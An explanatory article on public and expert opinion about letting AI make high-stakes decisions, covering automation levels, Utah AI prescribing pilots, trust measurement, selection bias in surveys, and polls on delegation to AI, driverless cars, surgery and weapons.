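# Public and expert opinion on letting AI decide in high-stakes work, and how experience with automation shapes it

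## What it means to let a machine decide, and how willingness is measured

Research on attitudes to automated decisions asks who would let a machine make choices with serious consequences, such as which drug a patient takes or whether an aircraft breaks off its landing. Engineers and psychologists began this work with autopilots and industrial control systems, decades before artificial intelligence (AI) reached the public. Pollsters and medical researchers have since joined them. Much of the research examines how experience with automation affects these attitudes. Airline pilots have worked alongside automation for their whole careers, many doctors now use AI, and a large part of the public has at least talked to a chatbot. It is hard to establish whether any of this makes people more willing to hand over a decision, partly because "letting AI decide" can mean several different arrangements.

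### From advice to decision

Software can have different degrees of control over a prescription, such as one for an acne cream. At the lowest level, it only informs the doctor, for instance by listing the patient's other medicines. It can also recommend a particular cream and let the doctor decide whether to prescribe it. With more control, it can prepare the prescription and send it to the pharmacy after an hour unless the doctor stops it. It can also send the prescription immediately, before any doctor has seen it.

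At some point in this sequence, decision authority passes from the doctor to the software. Decision authority is the right to make a choice take effect, rather than just advise whoever makes it. A simple test of who holds it is what happens if the doctor does nothing. The patient gets no cream if the software only recommends it, but does get the cream if the software acts unless the doctor vetoes.

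The US state of Utah is testing most of these steps with real patients. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health chooses acne treatments for adults from a fixed set. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterward, each day. In the last stage, doctors check only a weekly sample.

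An older Utah pilot shows why it matters which step a system has actually reached. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a doctor checks the renewals of the first 250 patients. After that, the AI sends approved renewals straight to the pharmacy and passes complicated cases to a doctor. But about three months after the launch, the office reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request, so the AI was still only an adviser.

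Scales of how much a machine decides come from engineering. Most later researchers cite the ten-level version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which builds on a scale Sheridan developed in the 1970s for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The model also separates four jobs a machine might take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore be highly automated in analysing a photograph of someone's skin but hardly automated in choosing the treatment.

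The table applies the ten levels to the acne cream. Its descriptions of the levels follow *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the design standard of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

| Level | What the machine does | The acne prescription | If the doctor does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | The doctor chooses alone | No cream |
| 2–4 | Lists all options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | The software proposes a cream | No cream |
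| 5 | Acts once a person approves | The software drafts, the doctor releases | No cream |
| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The prescription goes out after an hour | The patient gets the cream |
| 7 | Acts, then informs | The doctor reads about it that evening | The patient gets the cream |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs only on request (8) or when it judges this necessary (9) | The doctor looks a case up, or hears only about odd ones | The patient gets the cream |
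| 10 | Acts alone | No doctor takes part | The patient gets the cream |

Levels 5 and 6 are the core of what researchers call conditional autonomy, in which the machine decides but a person can approve, veto or override the decision. A doctor who must approve each prescription spends time on every patient and always has the final say, whereas a doctor with a veto has it only while paying attention, because prescriptions go ahead unless the doctor stops them. Two surveys can therefore both find majority support for "AI with human oversight" even if one asked about required approval and the other about a veto.

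Software can be classed as "autonomous" without having any authority to decide. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association (AMA) guide to classifying AI for medical billing codes, has three levels of "autonomous" software. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a doctor must accept or reject it. This counts as autonomous because the software reaches its conclusion without help. At Level II, the doctor gets a reasonable chance to stop an impending action. At Level III, the software starts treatment by itself and continues unless a doctor intervenes. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, 43 codes now rely on this scheme, including some for insulin dosing.

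In its 2003 standard, the FAA advised that when uncertainty and risk are high, automation should go no higher than Level 4 of the ladder, where it only suggests a preferred option. Nolla's supporters could reply that acne creams are low-risk. That is probably true, and the standard does allow high automation for low-risk tasks.

An AI can also have the authority to decide while a person remains accountable for the decision. Drug Topics (2026) reported that in the later phases of the Doctronic pilot, the AI will decide independently while a Doctronic doctor remains the named prescriber, and that the company has accepted liability for itself and its doctors. A doctor could reasonably refuse to answer for an AI's choices even with a high opinion of the AI.

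### Liking AI, agreeing to let it decide, and relying on it

Reports on surveys often conflate three measurements. A general attitude is how favourably a person views AI. Willingness to delegate is a person's stated readiness to give a machine decision authority over a given task. Observed reliance is what people do when they use a machine. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* gives as examples whether they choose manual or automatic control, which level of automation they select, and whether they accept the machine's advice. A doctor can be enthusiastic about AI, oppose letting it prescribe unsupervised, and still accept nearly all of its recommendations at the end of a long shift.

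Trust in automation is the expectation that a system will perform as needed when the outcome is uncertain and matters. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that most later work builds on, Lee and See place trust in a chain taken from social psychology. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude, willingness to delegate is an intention, and reliance is a behaviour. Each link can fail. Lee and See give the example of an operator who trusts an automatic system and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on.

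Trust and reliance generally rise together, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, but the strength of the relationship varies widely, and workload and risk also affect whether people use a system. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes studies in which trust and use diverged more sharply. Wiegmann and colleagues found that people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how much they used it. Schmitt and colleagues gave people a chatbot to help with comprehension questions and found a marked gap between reported trust and actual use, which they called the "trust reliance paradox".

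Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. Two people may follow the same advice, one because they trust the machine and the other because they have no better idea, and *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that their behaviour alone would not tell them apart. The same paper observes that many trust questionnaires mix questions about attitudes with questions about intentions. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) adds that researchers new to the field often write their own questions without validating them. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* recommends collecting both answers and behaviour, but few opinion surveys can do this.

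To judge whether people are right to rely on a machine, which none of these measures shows, researchers look at calibration, the match between how far people rely on a system and how reliable it is. Lee and See define it slightly differently, as the match between trust and the system's capabilities. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong. The FAA's standard distinguishes two forms, errors of commission and errors of omission. A doctor commits the first by signing off on a wrong dose despite contrary information in the patient's file, and the second by missing a dangerous drug interaction because the software failed to flag it. Algorithm aversion, the reverse of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

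The same person can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Suppose an AI makes 500 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and a doctor rejects exactly 20, all of them good. The doctor accepts 96% of the recommendations, which matches the share that are correct, but still makes 40 mistakes. Half come from accepting wrong recommendations (automation bias) and half from rejecting good ones (algorithm aversion). Matching the overall rate is therefore not enough, because the doctor also has to know which recommendations to doubt.

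### What counts as experience

"Experience" is at least as hard to define as "willingness". Task experience is time spent doing the job oneself, such as flight hours or years of clinical practice. Automation experience is time spent working with automated or AI systems on the job. AI familiarity is general exposure through personal use, reading or conversation. Tested knowledge is how well a person answers factual questions about AI, which can differ a good deal from how well informed the person feels.

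Task experience and familiarity with AI need not go together. A surgeon with thirty years of practice may never have used an AI tool, while a trainee uses one every day. The two can be negatively correlated, since people with long task experience are also older, and older people may be less familiar with AI. A survey that records only "years in the profession" cannot separate the effects of practice and age.

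Four predictions about experience compete in this literature.

One view is that familiarity makes people more willing to let a machine decide, because people fear what they do not know and seeing a system work replaces vague worry with a track record. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and colleagues set out to test this idea on driverless cars, surgery and weapons. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) offer some general support in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of surveys mainly from the United States and Britain. They found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, though they can also worry more about particular uses. However, Kohn and colleagues note that a person's general tendency to trust matters less as experience with a specific system builds up. If so, experience should move people's trust towards the level the system deserves, which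 would mean less trust in a bad system.

A rival prediction is that skill at the task lowers willingness. People deciding whether to delegate compare the machine with themselves, and experts have more reason than novices to favor themselves. Researchers have studied this comparison as one between trust in the machine and self-confidence. Experts are also better able to spot the machine's mistakes, and they may have more status to lose. But long practice could also teach people how often they make mistakes themselves, which could make them more willing to delegate. Studies rarely measure skill directly and usually use years of service as a rough substitute.

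Willingness to delegate may rise with experience and then fall. Beginners may learn enough to be impressed, then encounter failures that a demonstration never shows after they have handled hundreds of cases. Fitting a straight line to the data can miss this pattern. If 30% of people with little experience would delegate, 50% of those with a moderate amount and 30% of those with a lot, the line is flat, and a researcher who relied on it alone would report that experience makes no difference.

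The last prediction is that experience matters less than accountability and perceived safety. On this view, the doctor mainly wants to know who gets the blame when a prescription harms someone and how likely that harm is, and can't learn either from years of using AI. Researchers could test this by describing the same system to similar doctors and changing only who is liable. If the doctors' answers vary a lot with liability and little with experience, that would support the prediction.

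More than one of these can be true, since they partly concern different things. Familiarity with AI could make a person more willing to let it decide, while skill at the task makes the same person less willing. A study that counts both as "experience" might then show no overall effect.

### Why users and non-users differ before anyone uses anything

The usual evidence for the first prediction is that people who use AI are more willing to let it decide. But people who already favour AI are more likely to use it, so users and non-users differ before they have any experience with it. A hypothetical example shows how large this selection effect can be.

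Suppose that 300 of 1,000 doctors are keen on AI and 700 are wary. When an AI tool arrives, 80% of the keen doctors (240) and 20% of the wary ones (140) adopt it, which makes 380 users and 620 non-users. Assume also that using the tool changes nobody's mind. Whether or not they use it, 70% of keen doctors and 30% of wary doctors would let AI make a certain decision.

Among the users, 168 keen and 42 wary doctors would delegate, which is 210 out of 380, or 55%. Among the non-users, 42 keen and 168 wary doctors would delegate, which is 210 out of 620, or 34%. A survey would find a gap of 21 percentage points between users and non-users, even though the example assumes that use has no effect.

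Researchers cannot use a cross-sectional survey, which is taken once, to distinguish this story from one in which using the tool did win doctors over. The survey can show that experience and opinion go together, but not which came first. A repeated cross-section, which puts the same questions to fresh samples over time, can also mislead. If the tool spreads until 90% of the keen and 60% of the wary doctors use it, support among users drops from 55% to 46% because so many wary doctors have joined them. The tool would seem to have disappointed its users, even though support among all 1,000 doctors stayed at 42% throughout.

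Researchers can address this selection bias by questioning the same doctors before and after they get the tool, or by assigning the tool at random. Failing that, they can measure how keen each doctor was beforehand and compare users with non-users who were equally keen. In the example, keen users and keen non-users both stand at 70%. Selection also differs between jobs. Doctors can often choose whether to use an AI tool, but an airline pilot cannot opt out of the autopilot. That removes one source of bias in aviation, but it also leaves no non-users for comparison.

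### Reading the numbers

Among the same 1,000 doctors, the correlation between using the tool and being willing to delegate is about 0.21. A correlation measures how closely two things follow a straight line together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such pattern. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one that goes along with the other, here about 4%. So even a gap of 21 points leaves most of the differences between individual doctors unexplained.

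Medical surveys more often report an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who would delegate divided by the number who would not. Among users they are 210 to 170, or about 1.24, and among non-users 210 to 410, or about 0.51. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.4, where 1 would mean no difference. Users are 1.6 times as likely to delegate (55% against 34%), but the odds ratio is commonly misread as meaning they are 2.4 times as likely. The gap between the two figures grows as the behaviour being measured becomes more common.

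A confidence interval shows how much a result might be due to chance in who was sampled. If the 1,000 doctors were a random sample of a larger profession, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 1.9 to 3.1. If researchers drew many such samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. With only 100 doctors in the same proportions, the interval would run from just above 1 to 5.5, which is compatible with almost no difference or a very large one.

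Use had no effect on anyone here, yet both results are statistically significant because their intervals exclude 1. The intervals account only for chance in sampling, so a bigger sample would make the misleading figure more precise without correcting it. Researchers often adjust an odds ratio for age, sex or speciality, which helps to the extent that these explain who was keen in the first place, but the data usually don't include keenness itself.

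Confidence intervals also leave out the effect of question wording, which can matter more than sample size. Dreksler and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on how a survey frames its questions, whom it samples and when. A survey about the acne cream could ask whether AI should help doctors choose treatments, whether it should prescribe drugs without a doctor, or whether it should choose from a list of approved creams, with a doctor reviewing its choices every day. A newspaper could report the answers to any of these questions as "support for AI prescribing", though the first is about advice, the second sounds like Level 10, and the third describes the middle stage of the Nolla pilot. Someone who compares the AI with a good dermatologist nearby will also probably answer differently from someone who compares it with a wait of several months.

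## The general public and AI researchers: who would let AI make the final decision

Americans use AI much more than they did two years ago, but very few would let it make an important decision about someone without human supervision. The most direct evidence comes from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of surveys that Rutgers University researchers have led since October 2024. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes the latest wave, in which 5,154 US adults answered questions online between July 5 and August 1, 2026.

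In late 2024, half of US adults had used at least one major AI tool. By summer 2026, 72% had, and 27% used AI every day. Personal use rose from 45% to 68%. Among employed adults, use at work rose from 32% to 44%, and 31% said their job required it.

The researchers also asked about five decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and who gets priority for a medical procedure. For each, fewer than 10% of adults would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. More would let it assist, 34% with hiring and 26% with parole. Between 45% and 54% wanted no AI involved in each decision. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the report, describes people as "somewhat comfortable with a role for AI". That seems to overstate their comfort, since about half wanted AI to have no role in these decisions.

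About three-quarters of respondents also said that employers, companies and schools should disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them. Strict regulation was favoured by 59%, while 25% wanted minimal regulation.

The survey used a nonprobability sample, so each person's chance of being selected was unknown. The researchers set quotas and reweighted the answers to match the population on age, education, internet use and other traits. Weighting cannot correct for traits they did not measure, such as an interest in technology, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the sample would have to be badly skewed for a true majority to appear as fewer than 10% of respondents.

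### How willing AI users could be

Rutgers University does not break down the answers about decisions by how much people use AI, but the overall figures limit how many users could accept unsupervised AI decisions. Fewer than 10% of all adults would let AI decide parole cases, and 27% of adults use AI daily. Even if everyone who would let AI decide these cases were a daily user, they would make up at most 37% of daily users. At least 63% of daily users must therefore reject unsupervised AI decisions on parole, and the same holds for each of the other four decisions. Among everyone who has used a major AI tool, at most 14% could accept unsupervised AI decisions.

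Many users must want AI kept out of some decisions completely. Only 28% of adults have never used a major AI tool, so when 45% of adults oppose any AI in a decision, at least 17% of adults must be users who oppose it, which is nearly a quarter of all users.

So using AI is not enough to make most people give up the final decision. It could still make people more willing to do so, because these limits don't rule out daily users being many times as willing as everyone else.

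Daily users were about as worried about AI as adults overall (48% against 50%), but a much larger share said they understood the basics of how it works (82% against 59%). When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right on average and the whole sample got 48%, roughly what random guessing would score if everyone had to choose.

Ognyanova concludes that use seems to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. The survey cannot show that use has this effect, since confident people may be more likely to use AI every day. Still, the result is a problem for the idea that familiarity works by teaching people what AI can and cannot do. A defender could reply that general facts about AI are the wrong test, and that a daily user may know very well which of their own tasks it gets wrong.

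### How the wording changes the answer

The Rutgers figure of under 10% counts only people who would accept an unsupervised AI decision. A Swiss survey suggests that many more may accept AI decisions that a person checks. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 1,514 people in early 2022 and a new sample of 1,488 in summer 2023. Respondents considered seven decisions, including detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, granting loans, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. For each, they chose the best of four arrangements: AI alone, AI with a human who always checks and intervenes if necessary, a human with advice from AI, or a human alone.

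Averaged over the seven decisions in 2023, 7% chose AI alone, 26% chose AI with a human check, 41% chose a human with AI advice, and 26% chose no AI. About a third would therefore let AI decide, but four-fifths of that third wanted a person to check it. Most of them would appear as opponents in a survey that offered only unsupervised AI.

The average combines decisions that drew very different answers. About 40% of people wanted only humans involved in the most serious decisions, such as releasing prisoners or choosing whom to interview for a job. Only about 3% would let AI decide unsupervised to stop a patient's therapy. It isn't clear whether respondents took "always check" to mean approving a decision before it takes effect or reviewing it afterwards.

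YouGov came closest to asking Americans whether AI should need human approval before it acts. In December 2025, it asked 1,287 adults which things on a list they would never trust AI to do, even in principle. Of these adults, 68% selected acting on their behalf without their reviewing each action, and 63% selected making political decisions. The 32% who did not select the first item would not necessarily let AI act alone, and the question does not show how many people would be satisfied with the power to veto AI's actions.

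Separate YouGov questions suggest that people trust AI more to advise than to act. While 31% trusted it at least somewhat to give information or recommendations, only 18% trusted it to make decisions or take actions. Neither question named a task, so some people may have thought of booking a restaurant and others of moving their savings. In a CBS News poll of 2,500 adults in March 2026, people were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less so with it diagnosing illness or handling their finances.

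Other survey questions are about AI's ability to make decisions. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 whether generative AI systems, which produce text or images, can make the right decisions without human supervision. About 22% agreed and 53% disagreed. Someone who agreed could still want a human judge to decide on parole, because a judge has to justify the decision and it can be appealed.

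The table compares these questions. The countries, years and tasks differ, so small differences between percentages mean little.

| Survey | Arrangement or belief | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rutgers University, 2026 | AI makes the final call unsupervised (five decisions) | Under 10% for each |
| Baumann and colleagues, 2023 | AI decides alone (average of seven decisions) | 7% |
| Baumann and colleagues, 2023 | AI decides and a human always checks | 26% |
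| Baumann and colleagues, 2023 | A human decides with AI advice | 41% |
| Rutgers University, 2026 | AI assists without making the final call | 34% for hiring, 26% for parole |
| YouGov, 2025 | Trust in AI to make decisions or take actions (no task named) | 18% |
| Eom and colleagues, 2025 | AI can make the right decisions unsupervised (a belief about ability) | 22% |

### Whether heavier users are more willing

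*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports two surveys of a panel that the center recruited by probability sampling. The center interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and splits the results by how often people had used AI in the past month. Neither survey asked who should make decisions. The results can show only whether heavier users expect more good from AI, which is at best a rough guide to how willing they are to let it make decisions.

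The table shows the share of each group that expected AI to have a positive effect over the next ten years. Light users had used AI between once and "a few times" in the past month, and heavy users had used it "many times" or almost every day.

| Area | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical research (spring) | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Education and skills (summer) | 14% | 23% | 44% |
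| Government services (spring) | 12% | 17% | 36% |
| The United States overall (summer) | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Jobs (summer) | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Privacy and data security (summer) | 6% | 6% | 7% |

Heavy users were three times as likely as non-users to expect AI to improve government services, the area on this list closest to decisions such as parole. Part of this gap exists because 31% of non-users had no opinion, against 11% of heavy users, but non-users were also more likely to expect harm (40% against 24%). The two groups differed little on privacy. Most heavy users (63%) and non-users (71%) thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Heavy users may well be more willing to let AI decide some things, but they are optimistic only about certain areas, and most still want more government regulation.

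Selection could account for much of the difference. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025. About 6% used AI every day both at work and in private, and they were less worried than the public about every harm on the company's list. Nearly two-thirds of them said they were early to try or adopt new technology, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic thinks their lower worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. This interpretation is more credible because an AI company might have preferred to conclude that using AI reassures people.

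Anthropic also asked people how well AI could perform 14 tasks at work and how much AI they wanted in their own job. They wanted more AI in the tasks they thought it did well. But nearly half wanted none in their own research or data analysis, which were among the tasks they rated it best at.

The best evidence that people who use AI more are also readier to rely on it comes from what they report doing. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll from May. About a quarter of adults had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it elsewhere, compared with 58% of those who used AI several times a day. The network released the results on the day of a gala sponsored by several AI companies, although a high rate of acting on unchecked answers does not reflect well on the industry.

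The gap may only reflect how many answers people get. If everyone acted on 4% of the AI answers they received without checking them, someone who got 7 answers a week would have a 25% chance of doing so at least once that week, and someone who got 20 would have a 56% chance. The heavy user would seem far more trusting even though both treated each answer the same way. In the same poll, the most frequent users were also more likely to say that they always check AI answers (34%, against 15% of all adults). The people in this poll also chose to act on the advice, so they still made the final decision, even when they made it carelessly.

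### What national trends can hide

The Rutgers results do not establish that using AI fails to make people more willing to let it decide, even though use has spread and willingness is low. Rutgers University reports how use changed after 2024 but gives no earlier figures for willingness on the five decisions. The share who would let AI decide could have doubled from 4% to 8%, for example, and still be under 10%.

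Baumann and colleagues asked the same question before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Support for human-only decisions rose from 18% to 26%. The share choosing AI with a human check fell from 30% to 26%, while the small share choosing AI alone hardly changed. But 55% of the second sample had never tried ChatGPT, so the whole shift could have come from people who had only heard or read about it. The two samples also contained different people, so it is unknown whether those who tried ChatGPT became more or less willing to let AI decide.

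The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup and Bentley University polling reported in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Among adults under 30, it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Yet 51% of Generation Z used AI every week in YouGov's poll, twice the share of baby boomers. Pew Research Center (2026) found opinion more stable among adults as a whole. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned, about the same as a year earlier.

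Americans rated AI's abilities slightly higher even as they became more worried about its effects. Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI gave worse advice than people fell by 5 points for medical advice and 6 points for financial advice. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI did about as well as people, rather than better. Opinions of its hiring recommendations did not improve. These questions did not cover whether AI should make the decision, but the results show that people can think better of AI's skill without viewing AI more favorably.

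The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), however, reports that optimism about AI products and services grew between 2022 and 2025, though unevenly, in international polls by Ipsos. Ipsos asked whether such products had more benefits than drawbacks, which again measures whether people like AI.

A steady national figure can also hide large changes that cancel out. In the Rutgers surveys, about 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in both late 2024 and August 2026, but confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Using AI could likewise make some people more willing to delegate to it and others warier, leaving the total unchanged.

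Comparing users with non-users over time can mislead, because people move between the groups. Between spring and summer 2026, the share of heavy users in the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys who expected AI to benefit the country rose from 23% to 29%, and the share of non-users who expected harm rose from 46% to 54%. Both shifts could have happened without anyone changing their mind, if some people who disliked AI stopped using it. Over the same months, heavy users fell from 38% to 34% of adults and non-users rose from 16% to 21%, while the share of all adults expecting a benefit barely changed, from 17% to 18%. Chance could also explain the shifts, because the groups are small.

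Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times. Their average view of AI's effect on the country hardly changed, but the correlation between their first and second answers was only 0.64, which means the first answers explain about 41% of the variation in the second. A good many people therefore gave a different answer four months later, though some of them probably just hesitated between neighbouring options. Annenberg did not report whether people who had begun to use AI more were the ones who became more positive, which would be a much better test of whether experience changes opinion than any national trend.

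Those interviews also show that opinion can change quickly for reasons unrelated to personal use. Opposition to new data centers nearby rose 12 points in four months, from 49% to 61%, and it rose by the same amount among heavy users.

New users may also be warier than early ones, which would lower average support among users, as in the earlier example of doctors adopting an AI tool. Most early users chose to use AI, but nearly a third of workers now say their job requires it. These workers' answers would be especially informative because self-selection affects them less.

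### People who build or study AI

AI researchers have far more experience with the technology than even heavy chatbot users, so if familiarity makes people willing to let AI decide, the effect should be clearest among them. However, the main surveys that put the same questions to researchers and the public have focused on what AI will do and whether that will be good.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* compares 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts, who were drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts were also more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally (76% compared with 24%).

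Experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but they were about as likely to want more control over how it is used in their own lives (57% of experts and 55% of the public). People who want more control may still be willing to delegate decisions to AI, since they might only want to switch off an AI feature on their phone. In each group, 55% were highly concerned about bias in decisions made by AI.

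Gender does not fully explain why experts were more optimistic than the public. Men were more positive about AI than women in both groups, but 36% of female experts expected a positive effect on the country, three times the share of women in the general public. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. This difference between people with similar technical knowledge may be due to where they work or what led them to work there.

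In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 possible developments, including some in which AI itself makes decisions. Each person rated a random 15 for likelihood, risk, usefulness and whether they would be good or bad overall. On a scale from −100 to 100, the experts' average for usefulness was 15 and the public's was −5. For overall value, the experts were close to neutral, with an average of −4, while the public's average was −20.

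The public and the experts differed noticeably over AI deciding legal cases and making political decisions, but largely agreed about medical diagnosis. These ratings are closer than Pew's to measuring whether people would let AI make the final decision. But an expert could think AI judges are likely, and even useful, and still want a human to confirm each verdict. The expert sample was also small, mostly male and much younger than the public sample, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts.

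In the newest comparison, *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared what US adults and Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to do. Many of the staff are not researchers. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

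According to the Korean summary, the researchers attribute the gap to different experiences of what AI can do. This is plausible, since 26% of US adults who use AI at work said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, so many of the staff may have held these views beforehand. And an engineer who expects AI to write nearly all of their code by 2030 may still insist on approving it before it runs.

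## Driverless cars, surgery and weapons: opinion among people with and without experience

AI researchers chose their field, so their optimism is weak evidence of how familiarity with AI affects other people's opinions. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) measured how familiar ordinary Americans were with AI and asked what they thought of four technologies that would work with little or no human input: self-driving cars, surgical systems, weapons, and defences that respond to cyberattacks.

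The researchers collected their data well before publication, surveying 1,000 US adults in late 2018 and another 1,000 in late 2020 as part of a large academic election survey. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and many respondents probably knew AI mainly as software that recommended films.

All four machines would have broad authority to make decisions. The weapons, for example, would choose targets and fire without human input once someone had activated them. Respondents rated their support for each development from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). They also said, in answer to a separate question, whether they would use the technology themselves.

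### What familiarity predicted

The 2020 survey scored familiarity with AI from 0 to 5. People got one point each for using AI at home, using it at work, and letting it choose music or films, plus one for each of two quiz questions they answered correctly. Nearly two-thirds scored 0 or 1, and 3 people out of 1,000 scored 5.

People with higher familiarity scores were more supportive of driverless cars, surgery and cyber defence, but not of weapons. According to the paper, going from low to high familiarity was associated with 9% more support for cars, 10% for surgery and 6% for cyber defence. In the appendix, however, these figures match the change for a single step on the index, in hundredths of a point on the four-point support scale. Someone who scored 3 would therefore be about 0.28 points more supportive of driverless cars than someone who scored 0.

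Women were 0.42 points less supportive of driverless cars than men of the same age, education and political leaning. A statistical model with the full familiarity index explained 20% of the variation in support for driverless cars, while one that used only the quiz explained 19%.

The table shows how much support changed with each step up on a measure. An asterisk marks a result that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no link.

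| Measure | Cars | Surgery | Cyber defence | Weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full familiarity index | 0.093* | 0.100* | 0.061* | −0.012 |
| Uses AI at home or work | 0.158* | 0.200* | 0.080 | 0.088 |
| Lets AI choose music or films | 0.196* | 0.200* | 0.121 | 0.024 |
| Quiz score | 0.019 | −0.004 | 0.042 | −0.143* |
| Used ride-hailing apps | 0.185* | 0.089* | 0.094 | 0.146* |

Self-reported use accounted for most of the link between familiarity and support. People who did better on the quiz were less supportive of weapons and no more supportive of the other machines. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that the quiz may have been too hard. One question asked which of four statistical techniques was not an example of "supervised learning". But the result resembles the later Rutgers finding that daily AI users felt better informed than other people without knowing more.

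Using AI at home or work predicted slightly more support for weapons, although the full index did not. The paper reports this link as significant at the usual 5% level, but in its table the link reaches only the looser 10% level. The first four rows of the table contain 16 tests, so one or two would be expected to reach the 10% level by chance if familiarity made no difference. The researchers had expected familiarity to matter less for weapons because almost nobody has personal experience of them. Horowitz and Kahn later studied military AI more directly, in a nine-country experiment on identifying aircraft.

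### People who already let someone else drive

Horowitz and colleagues also proposed that people who already delegate a task to another person will be more willing to delegate it to a machine. Someone who takes an Uber, for example, already lets someone else drive and would only have to accept a machine as the driver.

The results for driverless cars fit this idea. Among the 564 people who had never used ride-hailing before the pandemic, 42% supported driverless cars, compared with more than 60% in every group that had used it. Willingness to ride in one also rose with use, from 32% of people who never used ride-hailing to 50% of those who used it a few times a year and 58% of those who used it a few times a month. It was higher still among more frequent users, but there were fewer than 50 of them.

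People who used ride-hailing were more supportive of autonomous weapons as well as driverless cars, and the link with weapons was about four-fifths as strong as the link with cars. Ride-hailing doesn't involve giving up control of a weapon, so a likelier explanation than experience is that its users are more open to new technology in general. The researchers adjusted for age, education, party and several other traits, but their main models left out income and any measure of interest in technology.

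Market research supports the same conclusion. GWI's *Autonomous vehicles* (2025) reports that 34% of ride-hailing users were comfortable with driverless cars, and suggests that this is because they are used to not being in control. But the figure was 44% among owners of electric cars, who presumably do most of their own driving. Being used to letting someone else drive can't explain the whole pattern, but it may still have some effect, since ride-hailing predicted support for driverless cars more strongly than support for anything else.

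### Whether familiarity breeds contempt

The "contempt" in the study's subtitle, "How Familiarity Breeds Both Trust and Contempt", refers to the earlier prediction that people are less willing to let a machine take over a task they are used to doing themselves. The study has little evidence for this prediction.

One test compared people with and without a driving licence. The 123 people without one were more favourable to driverless cars, averaging 2.52 against 2.37 for licence holders, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference would be hard to interpret, because driverless cars offer more to people who can't drive, and they could favour the cars without trusting them more than drivers do. A licence is also a poor measure of task experience, because a new driver counts the same as a taxi driver.

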